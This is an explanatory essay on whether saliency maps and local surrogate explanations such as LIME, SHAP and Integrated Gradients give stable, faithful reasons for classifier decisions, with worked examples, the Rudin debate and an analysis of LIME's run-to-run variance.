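# Do saliency maps and local surrogate explanations give stable, faithful reasons for a classifier's decisions?

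## How local surrogates and saliency maps are made, and what stable and faithful mean

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, for example 0.9 for "wolf" and 0.1 for "husky". Training on labelled pictures sets a very large number of internal weights, and a person cannot tell from inspecting them why the classifier labelled a particular picture a wolf. People who rely on the classifier may still want to know, because it can be right for a bad reason, for instance if it has learned to recognise the background instead of the animal.

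Attribution methods try to explain a classifier's decision after it is made. An attribution is a score for each part of an input, meant to measure how much that part contributed to the model's output. A saliency map, or heatmap, displays the scores for pixels or regions as an image. A local surrogate is a simple model, usually linear, that an analyst fits to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one input. Its coefficients serve as the explanation.

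*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known local surrogate, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). In one of its examples, Google's Inception network gives a picture probabilities of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador", although the guitar is acoustic. To explain the "electric guitar" prediction, LIME highlights a handful of image patches, including the fretboard. How useful this explanation is depends on whether a second run would highlight the same patches and whether the network really relied on them.

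### LIME step by step

LIME only sends inputs to the classifier and reads the outputs, so it needs no access to the classifier's internal workings. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes each step of the default image version.

LIME first divides the picture into superpixels, connected groups of similar pixels that it keeps or removes together. The default algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels by colour and position. The number of superpixels, $d$, is typically around a hundred.

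Next, LIME makes altered copies of the image, 1,000 by default. For each copy, it flips a fair coin for every superpixel and records the results as a mask $z$, a list of $d$ ones and zeros. A one keeps the superpixel, and a zero replaces it, by default with its own mean colour. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that a patch of nearly uniform colour looks almost the same after this replacement, so its score can be near zero even when the patch matters to the prediction. LIME then runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability $y_i$ of the class in question.

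Copies with most of the picture missing tell little about the original, so LIME gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original. It then fits a linear model to the masks and outputs by weighted least squares:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i\,\bigl(y_i - \beta_0 - \beta_1 z_{i1} - \dots - \beta_d z_{id}\bigr)^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2 , \qquad \pi_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(\mathbf 1, z_i)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

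Here $\mathbf 1$ is the mask that keeps everything, $D$ is a distance between masks, and $\nu$ is the kernel width, which sets how fast a copy loses weight as it differs more from the original. The last term is a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the score of superpixel $j$, and the user usually sees the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

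More generally, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) look for the model $g$ that minimises $\mathcal L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$, where $\mathcal L$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the classifier $f$ near the input $x$, and $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is. In their own version, $\Omega$ allows at most $K$ non-zero coefficients. They pick the $K$ superpixels with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit their coefficients by ordinary least squares. The resulting explanation is sparse, whereas the ridge version gives every superpixel some coefficient.

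Accounts of LIME also differ on the distance. Garreau and Mardaoui use the cosine distance with a width of 0.25. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, a study of LIME's instability, write the weight as $\exp(-\lVert\mathbf 1 - z\rVert^2/\sigma^2)$, where the squared distance is the number of missing superpixels. They also give 0.25 as the default width. For a copy of a 20-superpixel picture with half the superpixels missing, the cosine formula gives a weight of about 0.5, while the second formula gives about $10^{-70}$, which is effectively zero. Anyone comparing results on LIME therefore has to check which distance the researchers used.

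LIME's explanation also depends on how the image is divided into superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui work out what LIME returns for a toy classifier that outputs 1 when every pixel of a certain shape is lit and 0 otherwise, assuming many perturbed copies of the image and black in place of hidden superpixels. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of about 1. If it spreads over three, each gets about 1/4 for the same classifier. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared several segmentation algorithms on real biological images and found that the regions LIME selects vary strongly with the algorithm. Quickshift, the default, agreed least with the regions a human had marked, but this does not establish which segmentation came closest to what the network used.

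### Two regions by hand

A picture with only two regions, A and B, has four possible masks, so we can do the whole calculation by hand. Suppose all four masked copies count equally, there is no penalty, and the classifier gives these probabilities for "wolf".

| A | B | Classifier's output | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.9 | 0.925 |
| kept | removed | 0.8 | 0.775 |
| removed | kept | 0.3 | 0.275 |
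| removed | removed | 0.1 | 0.125 |

With equal weights, each coefficient is the mean output with the region kept minus the mean output with it removed. For A this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 − (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.65, and for B it gives (0.9 + 0.3)/2 − (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15. The intercept is 0.125, and the third and fourth columns show how close the fit is. Garreau and Mardaoui's general formula for a very large kernel width gives the same two coefficients.

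The surrogate misses every output by 0.025. Region B adds 0.2 when A is absent but only 0.1 when A is present, because A already contributes part of what B would add. The difference, 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.1, is the interaction between the regions. More copies would not reduce the error, because a linear model gives B the same weight whether or not A is present.

Unequal weights change the coefficients. Under the cosine formula with width 0.25, the unaltered picture has weight 1, each copy with one region missing has about 0.5, and the copy with both missing has about 0.0003. That last copy then has almost no effect on the fit, and the coefficients move to 0.60 and 0.10. Both pairs of coefficients are valid. The first pair describes each region's effect averaged over the presence and absence of the other, and the second describes the effect of removing one region from an otherwise intact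 picture.

### Saliency maps from gradients

Gradient methods look inside the network. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, in which the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it in the immediate neighbourhood of one picture $x_0$. The slopes of that function form the input gradient,

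$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0},$$

where $S_c$ is the network's score for class $c$. Each entry gives the rate at which the score would change under a tiny change to one pixel. The saliency map shows the absolute values, and for a colour picture it takes the largest of the three channels. A single backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses, yields the whole map.

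Raw gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the slopes jump about at scales too small for the eye to notice. They moved in small steps between two pictures that a person cannot tell apart. The network classified every picture on the way correctly, yet the gradient at a single pixel changed sharply. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies:

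$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $M_c$ is the plain gradient map and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise on every pixel. They found that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range worked well, and that more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, often a black image, to the actual input $x$:

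$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral. The scores satisfy completeness, which means they add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. Because each score includes the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a black pixel measured against a black baseline scores zero even if the classifier relies on it, so the body of a black dog may stay dark on the map.

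Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. A convolutional network passes the picture through layers of filters, and the last of these layers holds a stack of small activation maps $A_k$, each of which records where one learned pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the gradients that flow into this layer to weight the maps. In the notation of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a technical review of these methods, the weight $\omega_k$ is the spatial average of $\partial f_c/\partial A_k$, and the heatmap is

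$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \omega_k A_k\Bigr),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The map therefore shows only evidence in favour of the class, and at low resolution.

### Scores from masks: RISE and Shapley values

RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues (2018), in *RISE*, designed for classifiers they could not look inside, works with random masks, as LIME does, but fits no model. It draws coarse on/off grids, enlarges them to the size of the picture and shifts them slightly at random. The score of pixel $i$, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) writes it, is

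$$a_i = \frac{\mathbb E\bigl[f(x\odot M)\,M_i\bigr]}{\mathbb E[M_i]} .$$

Here $M$ is the random mask and $x\odot M$ is the picture with the mask applied. Apart from the blur that the enlargement adds, the score is the average output over the masks that keep pixel $i$. In the two-region picture, if a fair coin decides whether to keep each region, A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.60. A region with no effect would score 0.525, the mean of all four outputs, so a RISE score is meaningful only relative to the other scores on the same map.

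Shapley values come from the theory of sharing costs among participants in a joint project. Put the parts of the input in some order, switch them on one at a time, and record how much the output rises when part $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of part $i$ is the average of that rise over all $d!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \Bigl[f(\text{parts before } i,\ \text{and } i) - f(\text{parts before } i)\Bigr].$$

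Two regions can be added in two orders. A raises the output by 0.7 if it comes first and by 0.6 if it comes after B, so its value is the average, 0.65. B raises the output by 0.2 if it comes first and by 0.1 if it comes after A, so its value is 0.15. These values match those from the equal-weight surrogate because there are only two regions; with three or more, they generally differ. The values sum to 0.8, the output's full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

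The number of orders soon becomes hopeless, and Kernel SHAP avoids them through regression. Tan and colleagues give it as LIME's objective with no penalty and with the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of parts the mask keeps. For the masks that keep everything or nothing the formula divides by zero, which in practice forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on those two copies. With all masks included, this regression returns the exact Shapley values.

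Two reasonable definitions of attribution can divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits $x_1$ with the whole increase, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the straight line between those points, while the Shapley calculation credits each variable with half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution is free of assumptions, because someone has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, and which altered copies count as near. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same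 prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Which methods involve chance

The table sorts the methods by whether a second run, on the same input and the same model, returns the same scores.

| Method | What it computes from | Same scores on every run? |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | one backward pass | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients between baseline and input | yes, for a fixed baseline and number of points |
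| Grad-CAM | last convolutional layer and its gradients | yes |
| SmoothGrad | gradients of noisy copies | no, the noise is random |
| LIME | outputs on masked copies | no, the masks are random |
| RISE | outputs on masked copies | no, the masks are random |
| Kernel SHAP | outputs on masked copies | only if it runs every mask |

LIME and Kernel SHAP would not be random if they ran the classifier on every possible mask. Two regions need only four masked copies of the picture, but 20 regions need 1,048,576, and the 72 superpixels of an example picture in Garreau and Mardaoui's paper need more than $10^{21}$. A sample of 1,000 covers almost none of these, and a different random seed draws a different 1,000, which causes LIME's sampling variance.

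### Faithfulness, local fidelity and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the classifier used, whether or not it looks sensible to people. It is hard to measure for a deep network because nobody knows exactly what the network used. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore tested LIME on classifiers simple enough to read. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews and limited them to ten words per review, so the words that mattered were known in advance. LIME recovered over 90 percent of them on average. This is evidence that the procedure can work, but the test covered only short lists of words and transparent models, and recall does not count irrelevant words in an explanation. For deep networks, researchers mostly remove the highlighted evidence and measure how far the output falls, which is the idea behind deletion and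 insertion scores.

Local fidelity is a narrower measure of how closely the surrogate's outputs match the classifier's on the altered copies. It is usually reported as $R^2$, the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, which is 0.994 in the two-region example. Tan and colleagues show an ImageNet picture on which LIME's $R^2$ is close to zero, so the coefficients describe very little. But high local fidelity doesn't guarantee that the surrogate captures the reason for a decision. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no set of present and absent superpixels can explain. If such a classifier keeps its answer when patches are removed, a surrogate with all coefficients at zero fits its outputs almost perfectly but leaves out the sepia tone.

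Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people expect the evidence to be. Much early work judged saliency maps by their plausibility, often explicitly. Smilkov and colleagues had no true answer to compare the maps with, so they looked at whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background.

An explanation can be plausible to people without being faithful to how the classifier decided, which is easiest to see with a deliberately flawed classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to separate wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. Wang and colleagues consider what happens when such a model labels a husky a wolf and the explanation comes from guided backpropagation, a variant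 of the input gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. This method partly reconstructs the input image, so it can highlight the husky. The resulting map looks right and would pass a test that checks whether the highlights fall on the animal, even though the classifier based its decision on the snow. A map that marked the snow would be faithful, but it would look odd to most people.

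### Three kinds of stability

Run-to-run stability is how closely explanations of the same classifier on the same input agree when only the explainer's random seed changes. Any disagreement therefore comes from the explainer alone.

An explanation method has input stability if its explanations agree for nearly identical inputs that receive the same prediction. A method without randomness can lack it, as the abruptly changing gradients in Smilkov and colleagues' experiment show. This is less clearly a fault of the method than instability across random seeds, because the network's slope did change between those pictures and the gradient map showed the change correctly.

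Retraining stability is how well explanations of the same input, or of the same features, agree across models trained from different seeds. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020), a checklist for describing explanation methods, includes whether an explanation of a fixed data point stays consistent across models trained on the same data. Explanations may disagree either because the explainer reacts to details that do not affect the output, which is a defect, or because the models learned to use different evidence, in which case faithful explanations have to differ.

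None of the three kinds of stability implies faithfulness, as an example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows. A network with a single input computes $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, so its output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero on every run, for every nearby input, and for any retrained network that learns the same function. A zero gradient gives $x$ no credit, even though $x$ is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 takes the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives $x$ a score of 1.

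## Three views of what these explanations are worth

In the one-input network whose output flattens out, the plain gradient gives $x$ a score of 0 and Integrated Gradients gives it 1. Researchers draw different lessons from disagreements like this. Some conclude that the plain gradient is a poor attribution and look for methods that follow better rules. Others, most prominently the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, conclude that nobody should base a serious decision on an explanation added after training. A third group says that both scores correctly answer different questions, and that people should state what they want to know before they pick a method.

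### Attributions can report the model if computed with care

Ribeiro and colleagues begin their case for LIME by conceding that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. But a doctor or a loan officer could not use a complete description of a deep network, since they could not follow even a linear model with hundreds of weights. To decide whether to act on one prediction, they need to know only how the model behaves close to that input. A simple function can be accurate there even if it is very inaccurate elsewhere, much as a straight line can follow a short stretch of a curve. A short list of weights can therefore be both readable and true of the model, provided it is used only near that input.

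"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also argues that people need more than accuracy figures to decide whether to trust a model. One text classifier in the paper separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a pattern specific to that dataset.

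Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a linear surrogate may fail if the model is highly non-linear even near the input. They propose measuring how well the surrogate fits and showing the user the result. They also expect sampling noise to do little harm, because LIME gives low weight to altered copies that are far from the input.

LIME's weights and penalty were still a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue that a few reasonable requirements remove the choice. They consider explanations that consist of a starting value $\phi_0$ plus one score $\phi_i$ for each part of the input that is present, and they ask for three properties:

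- Local accuracy: for the unaltered input, the starting value and the scores add up to exactly the model's output.
- Missingness: a part that is absent from the original input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if a second model gains at least as much from a part as the first model does, whatever else is present, then the part's score for the second model is at least as high.

Only the Shapley values have all three properties. The equal-weight surrogate for the two-region picture lacks local accuracy because its starting value was 0.125 instead of 0.1, although its scores matched the Shapley values. However, the proof depends on someone having already chosen what replaces a missing part.

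Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they found no experiment that could separate a bad attribution from a flawed model or from an artefact of altering the data. If a tester scrambles the top-scoring pixels and the output drops, the reason may be that the network was never trained on such pictures. If a map highlights the leaf under a butterfly, the method may be wrong, or the network may really use the leaf.

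"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" sets rules for attribution methods before proposing one. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient can break this rule even in a network with one input. Two networks that compute the same function must also get the same attributions, even if their weights differ, since training can arrive at either set of weights by accident. The paper's method, Integrated Gradients, satisfies both rules, as well as completeness and linearity.

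Completeness requires the scores to sum to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity requires that when two models are combined in a weighted sum, their attributions combine with the same weights. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of linearity for models that are sums of separate functions, one per feature. Each feature must get the score it would get if its function were the whole model. For example, if $F(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2+3x_2$, the output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 7 at the input (2, 1). Any method that is complete and linear in this sense must give 4 to $x_1$ and 3 to $x_2$.

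Such methods can disagree only where features interact, as in $\min(x_1,x_2)$, where Integrated Gradients and the Shapley calculation divide the credit differently. The axioms therefore narrow the choice of method but don't always settle it. Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that Integrated Gradients was unique within a class of methods. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it provides four new sets of axioms, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a class of methods.

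People who hold this view treat the known faults of attribution methods as engineering problems. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, sort the many published variants of LIME by the fault each tries to repair: poor locality, poor fidelity, hard-to-read explanations, instability, or long running times. They warn that the faults are connected, so repairing one can make another worse.

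### Explanations added after training should not carry high-stakes decisions

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, starts from the same concession as Ribeiro and colleagues and reaches the opposite conclusion. Her argument has five steps:

1. An explanation that agreed perfectly with the model would be the model, and nobody would need the original.
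2. People want an explanation because the model is too complicated to follow, so the explanation has to be simpler.
3. The explanation is therefore wrong for some inputs.
4. Someone who faces a single decision cannot tell whether it is one of them.
5. So that person can trust neither the explanation nor the model behind it.

She points out that an explanation which agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent. That may be tolerable for film recommendations, but a prisoner applying for parole needs the explanation of that one decision to be right.

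Rudin would not be satisfied even if an explanation model's outputs matched the original model's, because a second model can reach the same answers from different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so race could matter in ProPublica's model even if COMPAS does not use it. She would call such a fitted model a summary of predictions and keep the word "explanation" for what the original model computes.

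She separately objects that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map of the evidence for "flute" in the same picture. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct class hide this similarity from their readers.

Rudin proposes using models that people can read directly instead. This would be a drawback if readable models were much less accurate, but she argues that they don't have to be. For data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests, she finds little difference between complicated and simple methods. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. She suggests that simple models can match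 complicated ones because finite data usually permit many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one.

Pictures are harder, since a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin points to prototype networks, which learn typical parts of each class from the training pictures. To label a sparrow, the network compares patches of the new photograph with a stored head, throat or wing and adds up the similarities. That sum is the actual calculation behind the label, and Rudin reports accuracy close to that of the original networks. But the similarities still come from the layers of a deep network, which are no easier to interpret than before.

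The weak point in Rudin's argument is the move from "wrong for some inputs" to "untrustworthy". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, accept that any explanation simpler than the model loses information. Critics will therefore always find a counterexample, so they think finding another teaches little. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and ask researchers to judge faithfulness by degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for some tasks, models or regions of inputs but not others. If researchers could establish for which inputs a method is faithful enough, step 4 would fail, because the user would know when to rely on the explanation.

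They also warn against accepting claims that a model is inherently interpretable without testing them, so a prototype network has to pass the same tests as LIME. Attention, a mechanism inside language models that weights the words of a text, was called inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflect the model's reasoning. However, they share Rudin's concern that a judge could mistake a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the model's real reasoning. Their 2020 reply was more a proposal for research than a refutation, because it left others to develop the scale for measuring faithfulness.

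*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that human experts also give partial accounts of their judgements and are subject to confirmation bias, yet nobody proposes to do without their explanations. The comparison is limited, since a court can cross-examine an expert, but the paper concludes only that these methods should be refined and systematically validated.

In a second reply, Rudin's critics defend local methods by noting that LIME is meant to approximate a model only near one input, so errors far away do not count against it, and that a gradient is the exact slope at one point. But even an exact local description may give a user very little information. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of candidate functions than the prediction alone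 did. If a user knows only that the model is some differentiable function, the gradient at one input is not informative, because the function can change almost arbitrarily a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small, or that the same explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Their proofs concern tabular data, and they leave images for later work. The results support Rudin's doubts about arbitrary black boxes, but they also identify what a developer can disclose to make a local explanation informative.

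### An attribution is good or bad only for a stated question

Some researchers think the dispute so far is badly posed, and two toy classifiers show why. Each looks at two patches of a picture. The first outputs 1 if both patches are visible, the second outputs 1 if at least one is, and each outputs 0 otherwise. Each patch has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both classifiers, which is hard to fault as a division of credit because the patches play equal parts. But if the right patch stays visible, hiding the left one changes the first classifier's output and not the second's. Since the scores are identical, a user can't learn from them whether hiding the left patch would change the output.

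Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods can also face this difficulty with realistic models, so much so that a user may do no better than guessing. They cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's survival result. In general, a score of zero does not justify that conclusion.

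They advise defining the task first and then querying the model directly. If a hospital wants to know whether a classifier reacts to a watermark on X-rays, it can change the watermark and watch the output. They calculate that, for ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries would catch over 90 percent of the models that react, with no false alarms. This is far more than LIME's default of 1,000 copies, but these error rates are guaranteed.

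Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) reach a similar position in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* by treating eight common methods, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, as simple approximations to the model over different neighbourhoods. They conclude that no explanation is best until someone specifies which neighbourhood matters. In the one-input network, the gradient of 0 is correct for slight changes to $x$, which do not change the output, and the Integrated Gradients score of 1 is correct for the change from the baseline, because $x$ accounts for the output's entire rise.

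On this view, an attribution is like a statistical average. Average income is useful for some questions about a country and misleading for others, but it is neither faithful nor unfaithful to the country. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue for this comparison in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* and complain that research papers rarely discuss how the numbers relate to the questions people have. Rudin similarly proposes speaking of summaries, although she draws a harsher conclusion. Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that the question of which of two conflicting methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep.

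Fixing the task first is difficult because people often do not know what to ask. Nobody would have thought to query the newsgroup classifier about the word "Posting" before LIME displayed it. Even if an attribution proves nothing alone, it can be a valuable source of suspicions to check with direct queries. This use is less demanding, but the feature actually responsible must still appear near the top of the list on more than one run.

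### Where the views part

Running LIME more than once on the same image would test Ribeiro and colleagues' confidence about sampling noise. If a few thousand altered copies of the image reliably produce the same patches, critics should drop the charge that explanations change between runs. If the patches become stable only with more computation than users can manage, or only after changes that make the surrogate fit the classifier worse, defenders should stop presenting a single run as a description of the model. Neither result should change Rudin's view much, because a surrogate can give the same explanation every time and still be too simple to represent the classifier.

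An explanation that changes after a tiny change to the input is harder to interpret. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests rest on an unstated assumption that a model which decides similarly on similar inputs must have reasoned similarly. Anyone who accepts this assumption has to call the changed explanation unfaithful, but a defender of gradients can answer that the gradient really did change. Independent evidence that the network kept using the same parts of the image should lead the defender to concede that the explanation is unfaithful.

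Retraining also raises the question of whether people want the reasons of one model or reasons that hold for every good model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when equally good models rank features in conflicting ways, no single ranking can match each model, stay the same across models and order every pair of features. This is a problem for a biologist who reads the ranking as a fact about genes, but not for a bank that must justify the one model it uses. If retrained networks receive different explanations but respond alike when the same evidence is removed, defenders should attribute the difference to the explanation method.

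Rudin's remark that saliency maps tend to trace edges suggests another check. Researchers can replace a network's learned weights with random ones and draw the map again. If the map barely changes, the method cannot be showing what the network learned, and its defenders should give it up, however well it satisfies the axioms. If the map changes completely, her complaint is much weaker against that method, though the map could still be wrong.

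The reply to Rudin that faithfulness is a matter of degree depends on whether anyone can measure it for an individual explanation. Most attempts remove the highlighted evidence, a kind of test that Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted. Rudin would have reason to soften step 4 if people could identify unreliable explanations before acting on them, using a score checked on networks whose evidence is known in advance. But if the verdict on a method changes with what replaces the removed evidence, such as black pixels or a blur, Jacovi and Goldberg's scale does not yet exist.

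If all sampling noise were removed, defenders of careful computation would expect the exact attributions to be useful in general, but Bilodeau and colleagues would not. Researchers could test this by taking a specific question, such as whether a watermark affects the classifier's decision, and comparing what the attribution indicates with what happens when they alter the watermark. If attributions did as well as direct queries across many such questions, with fewer calls to the model, there would be little reason to insist on specifying a task beforehand. If they did no better than guessing, computing them more carefully would not help.

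Rudin's preference for interpretable models also depends on a suitable one being available. The rule she suggests for high-stakes uses would ban a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well. If interpretable networks for images or video performed clearly worse than ordinary ones on an important task, the rule would permit the black box, and people would again need some way to examine its decisions.

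## Why LIME gives different answers on repeated runs, and how the variation is measured

How much sampling noise harms LIME's explanations depends mainly on how far the classifier departs from a linear function of the masks and on how many altered copies LIME draws. Ribeiro and colleagues expected little harm.

### How the draw changes the coefficients

In the earlier picture with regions A and B, the classifier's output was 0.9 with both regions visible, 0.8 with only A, 0.3 with only B and 0.1 with neither. Suppose one run happens to draw the first three of these copies, weights them equally and fits a linear model without a penalty. Three outputs determine the model's three numbers exactly, so the fit gives an intercept of 0.2 and scores of 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B. If a second run happens to draw the last three copies, the same method gives an intercept of 0.1 and scores of 0.7 for A and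 0.2 for B. B's score has doubled, although the picture and the classifier are the same.

If the classifier outputs 0.2 instead of 0.1 when both regions are missing, the regions no longer interact, and both draws give 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. For any number of regions, if the output is exactly linear in the mask, an unpenalised fit recovers the same coefficients from every draw that contains enough different masks. Variation between runs is therefore partly a sign that the linear model does not fit.

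LIME's default ridge penalty weakens this result slightly. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) point out in *Statistical stability indices for LIME* that the penalty biases the coefficients by an amount that depends on the sampled copies. A little variation can therefore remain even when the classifier is linear.

Feature selection makes the variation more visible. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, analyse the lasso version of LIME, which builds its list one feature at a time, each time adding the feature that correlates most strongly with the error left by those already chosen. If two candidates have almost equal correlations, a slightly different sample can reverse their order, and one of them may drop out of the explanation. Zhou and colleagues add that the lasso tends to admit irrelevant features early, which creates more opportunities for the list to change between runs.

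### How large the variation is

A simple case shows how the variation depends on the number of copies. Suppose that all copies count equally, that a fair coin decides whether to keep each region, and that there is no penalty. Write the classifier's output on copy $i$ as

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij} + e_i ,$$

where the $\beta_j$ are the coefficients of the best linear fit over all possible masks and $e_i$ is the misfit on that copy. Let $s$ be the typical size of the misfit, meaning the square root of its mean square.

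The misfit is not random, since the classifier returns the same output whenever it receives the same copy. It acts like noise because chance decides which copies, and therefore which misfits, enter the fit. Visani and colleagues give the textbook covariance of the coefficients in a weighted regression as $\sigma^2(X^\top W X)^{-1}$, where $X$ holds the masks, $W$ holds the weights and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. With equal weights, the calculation has three steps:

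1. Subtract the average, 1/2, from every mask entry, which changes only the intercept. Each entry is now +1/2 or −1/2, and its square is always 1/4.
2. Sum over the $n$ copies. Each diagonal entry of $X^\top X$ is $n/4$, and the other entries are close to zero because the coin flips are independent.
3. Invert the matrix and multiply by $s^2$. Each coefficient has a variance of about $4s^2/n$.

The standard error, which is the typical distance between a run's coefficient and the best-fit coefficient, is the square root of that variance:

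$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\beta_j) \approx \frac{2s}{\sqrt n} .$$

The approximation needs many more copies than regions. For the two-region picture, $s$ is 0.025, so 1,000 copies give a standard error of about 0.0016. The best-fit scores are 0.65 and 0.15, so no realistic draw of copies will reverse their order.

Regions with similar scores are much more likely to switch order between runs. Suppose $s$ is 0.1 and the true coefficients of two regions differ by 0.01. The errors of the two coefficients are nearly independent, so their variances add, and the estimated difference has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt2\,s/\sqrt n$. A run reverses the order when chance moves the estimated difference more than 0.01 in the wrong direction.

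| Altered copies per run | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that a run reverses the order | Chance that two runs disagree on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.028 | 36% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 0.0089 | 13% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 0.0028 | 0.02% | 0.04% |

At LIME's default of 1,000 copies, almost a quarter of pairs of runs would differ on these two regions. A picture with 100 superpixels contains 4,950 pairs of superpixels, so some pairs are likely to have similar weights. Visani and colleagues saw a similar problem when they ran LIME on a credit model with 100 variables. Many coefficients were low, and almost all the variables looked equally important.

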